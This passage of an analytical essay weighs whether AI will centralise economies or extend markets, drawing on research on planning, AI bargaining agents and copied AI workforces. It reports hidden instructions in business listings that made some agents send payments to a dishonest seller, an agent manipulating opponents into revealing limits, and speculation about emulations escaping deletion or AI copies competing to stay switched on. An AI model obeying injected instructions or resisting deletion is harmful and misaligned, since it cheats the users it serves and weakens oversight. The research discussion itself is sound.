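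Retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the American private sector, the share of an industry's sales held by its four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. According to research cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.

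These examples show that firms can profitably use computers to take decisions away from local managers. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because almost all of them predate language models and many predate the web. Mrs. Fields relied on a simple program and a product that is much the same everywhere. Large firms may also buy more software because of their size, and cheaper transport or lenient merger rules could have helped chains grow.

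A rise in national concentration can also leave local competition unchanged. If 100 towns each have four independent shops of equal size, the four largest firms have 1% of national sales. If the same four chains replaced the independent shops in every town, their combined share would be 100%, but customers would still have four shops to choose from. One of the studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to retailers expanding into new areas.

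Their only example of a modern AI system running a business is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. It lost money and made some very bad choices. A newer model would probably do better, but a profitable AI shopkeeper would not by itself give headquarters an advantage over independent owners, who could use one too. A better test would be whether firms that adopt AI then take more decisions away from their local managers than similar firms that don't adopt it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest such a study.

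According to Logic Mag, the socialists Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that a socialist economy could adapt the digital tools that big retailers already use to plan on a huge scale. But Walmart, like any retail chain, plans using prices it didn't set. If it owned the whole economy, it would need a substitute for them.

### What would keep decisions local?

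Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that several forces could limit centralisation. Some knowledge may be hard to codify, such as how to fold laundry or read a customer's face. Machines have also been poor at handling rare cases, and radiologists may still notice an unusual disease that hardly appears in a model's training data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink as AI becomes able to learn from fewer examples.

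A radio message can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must make many of its own decisions. On Earth, a signal can travel halfway round the world through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second. That is too slow for some financial trading and air combat, but fast enough for a café to order milk.

Contracts remain incomplete even between AI systems, because nobody can list every future situation in advance and systems that act quickly will create new situations for each other. A local system may therefore need the right to decide how to respond to unforeseen events.

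Laws and preferences could also keep decisions dispersed. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. Many people would want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine were more consistent.

Not all of these forces preserve independent powers. A Mars rover makes its own decisions but still belongs to the space agency that sent it. Competition law does keep owners separate, but only while a government is willing and able to enforce it.

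Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to be useful in turbulent periods, so centralisation may not rise steadily. The rapid growth that some writers expect from AI could be one such period. If output doubled every year, last month's plan would be a poor guide to this month, so Hayek's problem of adapting to change would become harder even as computers became better at solving it.

### The Hayekian replies

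*Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) argues in detail against AI planning. One of its objections is that machine learning needs too much data. By the paper's rule of thumb, training a complex neural network takes about 10 million examples, but reliable quarterly figures for the American economy provided only 292 data points between 1947 and 2019. This objection is somewhat weaker now that language models can handle unfamiliar tasks with few or no examples, but a planner still has few past recessions to learn from.

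Another of his objections is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. People change their behaviour when the rules change, so data collected under the old rules can mislead. Suppose an airline studies who pays for business class, then makes free upgrades easier for some of those people to get. Many of them will stop paying and wait for the upgrade. The airline could not predict this from its old records alone. It would also need to know what the passengers want and how they make decisions. An AI system that could reason about this as well as an economist would have no special disadvantage, but it too would need more than the data to make its forecasts.

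His strongest objection concerns incentives, and he illustrates it with his own department at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year, someone must assign courses to about 32 professors. With a spreadsheet, that person can find the best timetable from the professors' stated preferences in a couple of hours. But a professor willing to teach a large new course has no reason to say so, because the department won't pay for the extra work. If it asked the professors to name a price for each course, they could exaggerate how much they disliked the popular ones. They could even complain about such courses for years in advance to mislead anyone trying to guess their preferences.

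AI could weaken this objection by watching what people do instead of asking them, but people who know a planner is watching may act differently. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design economic rules, acknowledges that participants might deliberately influence the system's training and that the resulting rules are not guaranteed to withstand manipulation.

The incentive problem would be smaller if AI systems did most of the work. A planner that owned its AI workers could inspect their records, copy the best workers, and not have to pay them. It would still need them to report honestly, which nobody can yet guarantee. It would also need to know what human consumers wanted, though consumers have less reason to lie about their preferences than human workers have to lie about their workload.

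Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may also weaken people's incentive to learn skills. Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues raise a similar concern in a 2026 working paper, which neosimbionte summarises in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*. They argue that AI agents can improve today's decisions while eroding the incentives that sustain shared knowledge over the long run. For example, a planner that copied everything its café managers knew might find ten years later that nobody had learned anything new about the neighbourhood.

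### Can a planner discover what nobody knows?

Economists who follow Mises and Hayek often say that even perfect data would not be enough to make central planning work. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation cannot replace the "competitive discovery process" of a market. In *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, Phelan and Wenzel (2023) expect markets to do better than central planning even with no limits on the amount, speed and variety of data, because markets do more than combine existing information.

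Suppose nobody in a town sells bread after 8 p.m. Sales records can't show how many people would buy it, and the residents may not know themselves until someone offers it. A baker who thinks they would buy it stays open late to find out. If the bread sells, others copy her. If it doesn't, she loses her own money and stops. Either way, her attempt creates information that didn't exist before. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing markets removes the entrepreneurs who make such attempts, and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate them.

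A planner could run experiments too. It could keep 50 bakeries open late and compare their sales with those of 50 others, which would probably be more informative than one baker's guess. Choosing what to try is harder. When many owners have their own money, an idea can be tried if just one of them thinks it's good. If one committee or one AI model has to approve every experiment, it may reject a good idea and prevent anyone from trying it.

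A planner could reduce this danger by giving thousands of AI agents separate budgets and different views, then letting them compete. It would have to let successful agents keep enough of their gains to try again, and not rescue those that failed. This would look much like a market, so followers of Hayek could fairly claim that it supported their view. But the planner would still own every budget and could cancel the competition at any time. A singleton could therefore get much of the benefit of discovery without giving up final authority.

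The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison is weak, because an abacus doesn't collect information. Boettke and Giguère (2026), in *Markets and Machines*, make the better point that people cited wartime planning, scientific management and early computers as reasons to think central planning could work, and were wrong each time. That record is a good reason for doubt, though none of those tools could do the work of the people whose knowledge planners lacked.

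On the other side, Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, think that better technology makes planning more feasible and that philosophical arguments about markets cannot settle the matter in advance. So far, there is little experimental evidence either way. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* uses a computer to compare several methods of allocating resources, but the production recipes are fixed, so there is nothing new to discover, as the paper acknowledges.

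The case against replacing every market looks strong, but it does not rule out an economy much more centralised than today's. A reader replying to the Cosmos Institute essay made this objection, and noted that neither a human body nor an ant colony has a central planner. A few enormous companies could trade with each other at market prices while planning almost everything internally.

### From larger firms to one authority

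Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's results depend on how much is gained by coordinating the assets. Two cafés that share a bakery may gain a lot from shared management, while a café in Lima and a shipyard in South Korea would gain almost nothing. They admit that the version of their model with many managers makes a strong assumption by using the same *λ* however many assets headquarters combines. If the gain differs between industries and places, the most efficient arrangement could be thousands of large firms, each made up of assets that work well together.

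Even one company that owned everything would not automatically be a singleton. In the model, the parties choose the form of ownership together, and nobody can take a café by force. Something outside the model enforces their agreement, usually a state, which could also tax the company, break it up or seize its property. The model therefore assumes a final authority without explaining who will hold it. Goldfarb doubts that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about decisions inside firms extends to command economies. He adds that if it does, the forces that favour small firms could just as well bring a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism".

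Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe ways economic power can turn into political power. Large firms can afford more lobbying, and companies whose AI systems select and summarise the news can influence what voters believe. A less educated population may be less able to defend democracy. In an email quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), Brynjolfsson called the risk of "extreme concentration — both economic and political" very real.

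These channels could help a company control a government, or a government control its own population. The information a planner gathers could help even more, because records detailed enough to predict what a household will buy may also reveal whom its members meet and what they complain about. A ruler might accept a less efficient economy in return for that knowledge. But this knowledge gives the ruler power only over people the police can reach, and other governments would still have their own armies and AI systems.

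## Could AI agents make bargaining cheap enough to extend markets?

AI that helps a headquarters plan for many people can also help those people deal directly with each other. If transaction costs fell almost to zero, people could use private contracts to settle many questions that managers and governments now decide. A complex economy would then have less need for anyone to be in overall charge.

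### A truck, a street and a detour

An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a deal. When a diesel truck takes a shortcut through a residential street, the residents breathe its fumes and get nothing in return. The usual remedy is a tax, a limit or a ban. Krier, following Ronald Coase, argues that the truck's owner and the residents could settle the matter themselves if bargaining were cheap enough.

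Suppose a detour around the street costs the truck's owner $4, and the fumes from driving through harm each of 50 households by 5 cents, or $2.50 in all. The truck should drive through, because the detour costs more than the harm it would prevent. With 100 households, the harm would be $5 and the truck should take the detour. The table shows the outcome of free bargaining in each case.

| | 50 households, total harm $2.50 | 100 households, total harm $5 |
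|---|---|---|
| Residents have a right to clean air | The owner pays them $2.50 to $4 and the truck drives through | The truck takes the detour |
| The owner has a right to use the street | The truck drives through and the owner pays nothing | Residents pay the owner $4 to $5 and the truck takes the detour |

The truck takes the same route whoever has the right. The right affects only who pays.

Transaction costs usually prevent such deals. If 50 households have a right to clean air, a deal would gain the two sides $1.50 in total before bargaining costs. If it costs $1 per household to contact the residents, agree a price and send the payment, bargaining costs $50. The truck takes the detour, even though every household would have accepted 6 cents. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent per household, bargaining costs 5 cents and leaves $1.45 to share. The deal becomes worthwhile once the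 cost is below 3 cents per household.

### Krier's proposal

Krier expects personal AI agents to negotiate, for pennies, deals that now cost $10,000 in legal fees. An agent would learn its user's preferences from conversations and past choices, then state them in far more detail than a law could. It might specify that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if that added less than ten minutes to their commute.

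Prices could then change with circumstances. A family whose child has asthma could charge more to let a truck pass. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, every agent on the route could cut its price to zero, or even pay her to pass, because the residents would want her to get there quickly.

Agents could also form coalitions. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, 10,000 residents would find it hard to organise, but their agents could agree on a joint price almost instantly. On some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have agents cast one equal vote per person instead of letting the highest bidder decide.

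### The household that holds out

Now suppose that 49 of the 50 households ask for 5 cents and the last one asks for $2. The total is $4.45, so the truck takes the detour and no household gets anything. The last household's demand was still a reasonable gamble, because it didn't know what the detour would cost. If the detour had cost $5, the household would have made a $1.95 profit. Small exaggerations can do the same damage. If every household asks for 9 cents, the total is $4.50 and the truck again takes the detour.

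Krier's first remedy is a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and the software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the owner accepts, the club divides the total equally among the households. A household that adds 50 cents to its figure therefore gains only 1 cent, and the higher total may lead the owner to reject the offer.

Equal payments work less well if the harms differ. Suppose the family with the asthmatic child really loses $1 when the truck passes, while the other 49 households lose 5 cents each. The total harm is $3.45, so the truck should still pass, but an equal share of that is 6.9 cents, which leaves the family 93 cents worse off. The club could instead pay each household what it asked for, but then households would again gain by exaggerating. If the club let the family refuse, any other household could hold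 out too.

Another remedy is a tax on declared values, often named after the economist Arnold Harberger. People regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim, so a homeowner who blocks a development by valuing a house at $10 million must pay tax on $10 million. If the tax were 10% for each request to let a truck pass, an honest claim of 5 cents would cost half a cent and a claim of $2 would cost 20 cents. But the family with the asthmatic child would pay 10 cents on an honest claim of $1. Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose from the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents.

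Even if bargaining were free, some worthwhile deals could still fail. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for cases where each side knows only its own costs and neither can be sure that a deal is worth making. In such cases, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless it forces someone to take part or brings in money from outside. Both sides have reason to exaggerate, which sometimes prevents a deal that would have benefited them both.

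The loss can be moderate when one household bargains with one truck owner. In one example, the harm to the household and the cost of the truck's detour are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $4. The best voluntary procedure that needs no subsidy produces a deal only when the detour costs at least $1 more than the harm. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gain. The loss could be much larger if 50 households each had a veto.

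Faster bargaining doesn't remove this limit, but AI could ease it by making private facts easier to prove. A neutral system could check a child's medical records and tell the truck's owner only that the child has asthma. Checking how much the family minds the noise would be much harder.

### What would change in existing markets

Krier mostly discusses harms that nobody buys or sells today, whereas Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider existing markets in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect AI agents to appear first where people already use human agents or large matching sites, as in housing and recruitment. Because an AI agent's time costs little, it can haggle with many sellers at once and start very early. In one of their examples, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

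Agents could also make it practical to use better ways of matching people. In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure in which applicants first apply to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. When the applications stop, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But everyone has to rank their options first, and few people want to rank 3,000 jobs. An agent could draft the ranking from a paragraph about what its user likes.

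Making deals easier also causes congestion. If a tailored job application takes no effort, people can send hundreds, and employers can no longer tell who is keen. One reader replying to Krier argued that some transaction costs are useful for this reason. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some of these costs deliberately, for example by charging people to post. Platforms will also need to check identities, since otherwise a household could invent nine others and collect ten shares of the truck owner's payment.

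Easier searching may not make sellers' prices converge either. Prices for the same product largely failed to converge after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected them to. Firms may respond to skilled buying agents by making their prices harder to compare.

Much depends on who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A shopping site's own agent may work more smoothly there but steer customers towards what the site wants to sell. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, because users could switch very easily. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, since platforms may block outside agents. If providers need their own large AI models to succeed, there may be only a few providers. Millions of people could then bargain separately while depending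 on the same two or three companies.

Cheaper bargaining would not necessarily shrink firms. Suppose a company would spend $10 on transaction costs to buy a service, or $8 on coordination costs to have its own staff do the work. If everything else costs the same, it uses its own staff. If AI cuts both costs by nine-tenths, they fall to $1 and 80 cents, and the company still uses its own staff. For markets to take over work from firms, AI would have to cut transaction costs by a larger proportion than coordination costs.

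In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues ask how closely markets run by agents will connect to the human economy. A test market where agents spend play money is *impermeable*, because a crash there hurts nobody outside. If the agents spend their users' savings, the market is *permeable*, and a crash could bankrupt people. The paper describes a drift towards a permeable market that nobody designed. Insulating it would require many parties to act together, which is hard.

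### Can AI agents find a good deal?

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers ordered from 300 businesses. Each customer wanted between one and three items, such as a particular dish, and one or two extras, such as live music. An order was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it included everything they wanted, and nothing otherwise. The experimenters measured the total value customers received, minus what they paid.

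When the experimenters gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did worse, but still better than if they had chosen the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.

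The agents also accepted offers too quickly, taking the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by replying one second sooner than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

Some agents were easy to trick. The experimenters had businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send every payment to the dishonest business. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current agents. But the difference between models suggests that people with weaker agents would be easier to cheat.

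### Do stronger agents win better terms?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 entrants from more than 50 countries each wrote negotiating instructions for an AI agent. Every agent negotiated against every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one task, they haggled over a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. In two others, they acted as landlord and tenant or as recruiter and job candidate. These tasks involved several issues, and both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

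Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals and, in tasks with several issues, earned more overall, but they got a smaller share of the deals they reached. Agents with forceful instructions got a larger share, but the two sides gained less in total. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden instructions to make its opponents reveal their limits, and those opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The best agent overall worked through both sides' goals and limits beforehand, and it reached a deal 81% of the time.

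Every agent in that competition ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether a stronger model would win. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) addresses this question. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their users to approve any of them, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

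Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, which didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

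The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gaps might well be larger in a market of strangers.

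*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found a similar gap among 18 models that each ran a simulated business for a year. A model that took a supplier's first offer would have kept 50% of the range over which the price could move. Kimi K2.6 kept about 60% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 81%. Results varied about four times as much across models as across types of supplier.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained. It also found that buyers' agents did worse against a monopoly whichever model they used, so good bargaining doesn't make up for having no other seller to buy from.

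Knowing what the other side wants may not help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI sellers with information about the buyer did no better, and sometimes did worse, while the buyer gained. The agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about each other but used them badly. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by adding accessories and cutting the allowance to $5,000, which brought them no closer to a useful exchange. Krier's agents would need to understand their users and neighbours and turn that understanding into offers that both sides prefer.

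If the gap between models persists, its effect on the distribution of wealth depends on who can get the best ones. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues note that software costs little to copy, but add that performance may depend on how much computing an agent uses. In that case, a bank could spend $10,000 on computing to win a negotiation in which its customer could afford only $10.

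### When many agents want the same thing

An agent that does well in a negotiation between two parties can fail in a crowded market. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), one agent learned from negotiations without competitors. When rivals competed for the same few buyers, it found far fewer deals. A version that had trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in use didn't match its training data.

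The technical standards for agents don't yet deal with competition for resources either. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists existing standards that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity. None of them determines who gets the resource if a thousand agents want it. Auctions can do that, but somebody has to run them and choose the rules.

Making trade easier can also concentrate it, leaving a market with more trade but fewer independent businesses. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 2011 experiment in which human customers relied on sellers with expert knowledge. The agents generally took part more often than people had, but their trade was much more concentrated among a few sellers.

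### Who would enforce the bargains?

If the truck's owner promises $3 and doesn't pay, suing would cost far more than $3. Krier suggests that the owner could pay into a neutral account in advance, and software could release the money when the truck passes. Agents could also refuse to deal with anyone with a record of cheating. But he accepts that courts would have to back these arrangements.

Someone must also decide who starts with which rights. Coase's result assumes that the starting right doesn't affect how much people value clean air, but a poor household may accept 5 cents for fumes that a rich one would want $1 to tolerate. More trucks would then drive through poor neighbourhoods. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which he admits is often slow and captured by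 special interests. He would also give poorer people public money for agents or computing. That would help them bargain, but they would still be more willing than the rich to sell clean air.

A harder problem is enforcing a bargain with the enforcer itself. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who asks why there is no *political* Coase theorem, under which rulers and citizens would bargain their way to better government. Suppose a dictator takes $10 billion a year and leaves the citizens with $90 billion. Without him, the country would produce $130 billion. The citizens could pay him $20 billion a year to retire and still have $110 billion, so both sides would gain. But the deal fails even if negotiating it costs nothing, because once he gives up the army he can't make them pay, and if he keeps it he can take the money and return to power.

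Krier replies that when agents put public prices on everything, theft becomes easier to see and politically riskier. He would also use AI to audit spending and detect corruption. These measures could work well where voters and courts can already punish a government. They would help much less against a ruler who controls the police and the data centres that run the agents, since he could ignore the audits or shut them down.

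Krier also excludes some harms from bargaining. No payment could make up for the release of a deadly pathogen, so he leaves such threats to the state.

His market therefore requires an enforcer that can make everyone else keep their contracts, and bargaining gives people no reliable way to make the enforcer keep its own. Easier bargaining would help less between governments than within a country, because no court above governments can force them to comply.

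### Agreements without a common court

Independent powers can still make agreements if each can check what the other is doing. Suppose two states agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, but neither wants the other's inspectors to read its secret files. They could let an AI auditor examine the files, answer a few agreed questions and delete its copies. Both states would have to trust the auditor's software and hardware, and the auditor would have to notice missing or forged records. Current systems are not reliable enough for that, though they could be useful for lower-stakes work such as checking a company's claims about where its supplies come from.

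AI could also help groups reach agreements. A mediating system could interview 300 people separately, identify where they disagree, and revise a proposal until most could accept it. An AI arbitrator could settle small disputes cheaply, and people willing to pay more could appeal to a human. A matching service could find people with compatible aims who would not otherwise meet.

Similar tools could let citizens check on their own governments. AI could compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and report contradictions without publishing the records. In Britain, the Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, and an automatic check might have exposed the problem much earlier. Institutions with something to hide would probably resist giving such a system access to their records, so access might require new laws.

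The same tools could help people who want to fix prices, commit crimes or seize power. Today, an officer planning a coup must sound out others one at a time, and any of them may report him. A confidential matching service could let each officer learn that 200 others would join, without naming anyone until enough had agreed. Opponents of the coup could organise in the same way, unless the plotters had better tools or could shut down the ones their opponents used.

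## When coordination becomes cheap, do separate actors merge?

If AI agents could bargain with each other at almost no cost, the companies and states they work for might stay separate and simply trade more. But AI could also make it much cheaper to run one very large organisation, and two AI systems might agree to replace themselves with a single one. Either change would reduce the number of independent powers without a war.

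### How large does a firm grow?

Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a firm expands until organising another task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else. Internal costs rise with size, partly because managers with more to oversee make worse decisions.

In the simplest version, dealing with an outside supplier costs *t* per task, and coordinating the *n*th task inside the firm costs *c* × *n*. The firm stops growing when the two are equal, so its size is

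n* = t / c

| | Market cost per task (*t*) | Internal cost (*c*) | Size of firm (*n**) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $1 | 100 tasks |
| Both costs fall tenfold | $10 | 10 cents | 100 tasks |
| Market cost falls tenfold, internal cost a hundredfold | $10 | 1 cent | 1,000 tasks |
| Market cost falls a hundredfold, internal cost tenfold | $1 | 10 cents | 10 tasks |

The size of firms depends only on the cost of organising work internally relative to the cost of using the market, so cheaper communication could make firms larger or smaller, or leave their size unchanged. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by helping managers direct distant work, but noted that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market by more.

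Suppose the economy consists of a million tasks, and 10,000 firms initially do 100 each. For one firm to do them all, *t*/*c* would have to rise 10,000-fold. But this depends on each extra task being harder to coordinate than the last. If every task cost $5 to coordinate inside the firm and $10 outside, regardless of the firm's size, the firm would have no reason to stop growing. So AI could favour a single giant firm either by making internal coordination vastly cheaper than the market or by stopping the cost of coordinating each extra task from rising as the firm grows.

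Millidge points out that better communication has so far come with larger firms and states, rather than many tiny contractors. He thinks this is because most of the cost of outsourcing lies outside the transaction itself. A contractor needs a well-defined job that both sides can check, while a manager can move an employee to a different project at short notice and share the company's secrets with them.

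### Workers who want the same thing

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI would remove most of what makes large organisations inefficient. In a human company, employees shirk, managers hide bad news and departments fight over budgets, and the company pays other people to watch for this. If every worker were an AI system loyal to the chief executive, the company could simply ask its workers what they knew. Considering only output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

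Merging can also end a conflict between companies that would otherwise both overcharge. Suppose one company has a monopoly on an ingredient that costs $20 a dose to make, and another has a monopoly on turning it into medicine, which it can do at no extra cost. At a price of *P* dollars, patients buy 100 − *P* doses a day. The ingredient maker does best by charging the medicine maker $60 a dose, and the medicine maker then does best by charging patients $80. Patients buy 20 doses, and the companies make $1,200 a day between them. If the companies merge, they do best by charging patients $60. They then sell 40 doses and make $1,600 a day.

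Patients and owners both gain from this merger. But the owners would prefer to stay separate if running the combined company added $500 a day in coordination costs, and would merge if AI workers reduced that to $50. Dai suggested that a country might anticipate this, put all its productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but wasn't sure that conflicting interests were the main problem. In his experience of large companies, he shared the company's goals, but its plan was too large and complicated for him to understand. Dai replied that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordinating them would bring a benefit. Shah then came to think that conflicts of interest were the larger problem.

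Tests of AI teams in 2025 and 2026 support Shah's original doubt. The agents had no careers to protect and all worked for the same experimenter, but they often failed to use each other's information. Sharing a goal is not enough to make today's systems work well together, though this may improve with better models.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a broader case in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He thinks people focus too much on how clever a single AI will be and overlook what AI workers could do collectively, given that their owners can copy and merge them. A fully automated firm could, for example, put a copy of its best manager in every office. He expects such firms to grow, coordinate and improve faster than any human firm.

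Copies of an agent can finish a project faster than one agent alone, but they have to share computing power and use some of it to coordinate. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 hours of computing time for a project. One agent takes 1,000 hours and spends all of them on the project. Ten agents finish in 100 hours, but if they spend a fifth of their time telling each other what they have done, the project gets only 800 hours of work.

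### Copied workforces

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explored the possible effects of copying brain emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Suppose an emulation is at its best an hour after waking. Its owner could save that state, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, so that every task gets a rested, focused worker. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best students and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, whereas self-interested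 emulations would try to escape.

The same method could produce loyalty. The owner could test a saved emulation with staged temptations and inspect its software, then make any number of copies with the same loyalties. The owner could keep the copies uniform by deleting each one before experience changed its mind. Shulman imagined a government staffing its army, police and civil service this way, perhaps assigning a copy to watch each of the other residents.

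He expected competition to favour such groups. If anyone can copy workers cheaply, wages fall until they just cover the rent of a computer. Even a modest advantage then lets superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. He also thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, partly because two rival ones could jointly staff the inspections a treaty requires.

Today's AI systems share some of these features with emulations. Every new session with a language model can start from the same saved weights, and the company can discard the session afterwards without the model's consent. But companies still lack a reliable test of a model's loyalties.

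Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that copies with different jobs learn different things, and that there may be no easy way to combine what they learn into one mind. If the owner keeps only the copy that is best on average, it may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Keeping the specialists means either letting their values diverge or spending resources to keep checking them.

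Frequent deletion means copies spend more of their time learning. If a copy needs two hours to learn a job and its owner deletes it after ten, it spends a fifth of its time learning. Deleting it after 100 hours instead cuts this to 2%, but gives its loyalties ten times as long to drift. The owner could save a new version once the copy has learned the job, but that version would include any drift up to that point.

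Hanson also noted that shared values are usually strongest in small groups. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a team agrees more than a nation does. He thought property and contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman described. For instance, an emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but saw no reason for one to cover the world.

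Dai thinks this problem would affect AGI less than emulations, because copies of an AGI could probably learn different jobs while keeping the same goals. That seems possible, but only if the goals don't refer to the individual copy. For example, two copies that each want to stay switched on will be rivals if there is only enough electricity to run one.

### When AI companies buy their customers

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes a route to concentration that doesn't depend on better coordination. He presents it as a worst case, not a forecast. Competition with China and the need for growth would lead the US government to exempt AI companies from many regulations and help finance them. These companies could then borrow more cheaply than others, and would use the money to buy up land, power stations, chipmakers and businesses that use AI.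 Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole" because it could swallow much of the world economy.

AI companies could also take the profits of the firms they supply without buying those firms. Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $5 million a year with an AI service that costs $1 million. Once the staff have gone and the firm has rebuilt its work around the service, the supplier could raise the price to $4.9 million. Rehiring would cost more than that, so the firm would pay. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*, and companies often solve it by merging with their suppliers.

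This works only if the customer has no alternative. Carvalho accepts that a black hole would be much less likely if AI were cheap and widely available, and he thought the release of China's open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 had improved the chances of that. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, so the accounting firm could threaten to switch, and the supplier could charge extra only for the difference in quality.

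Even Carvalho's worst case has two centres, one in the United States and one in China. The US companies also depend on their government for exemptions, finance and protection from spies. The companies might gain great influence over the government, but it could still withdraw that support as long as it controlled the police and the army.

### Can two AI systems become one?

Companies can merge, and Dai and others have suggested that AI systems could too, by building a new system that pursues a weighted sum of their goals and handing everything over to it. Human rivals can't do this, because nobody can build a person who is guaranteed to want what both of them want.

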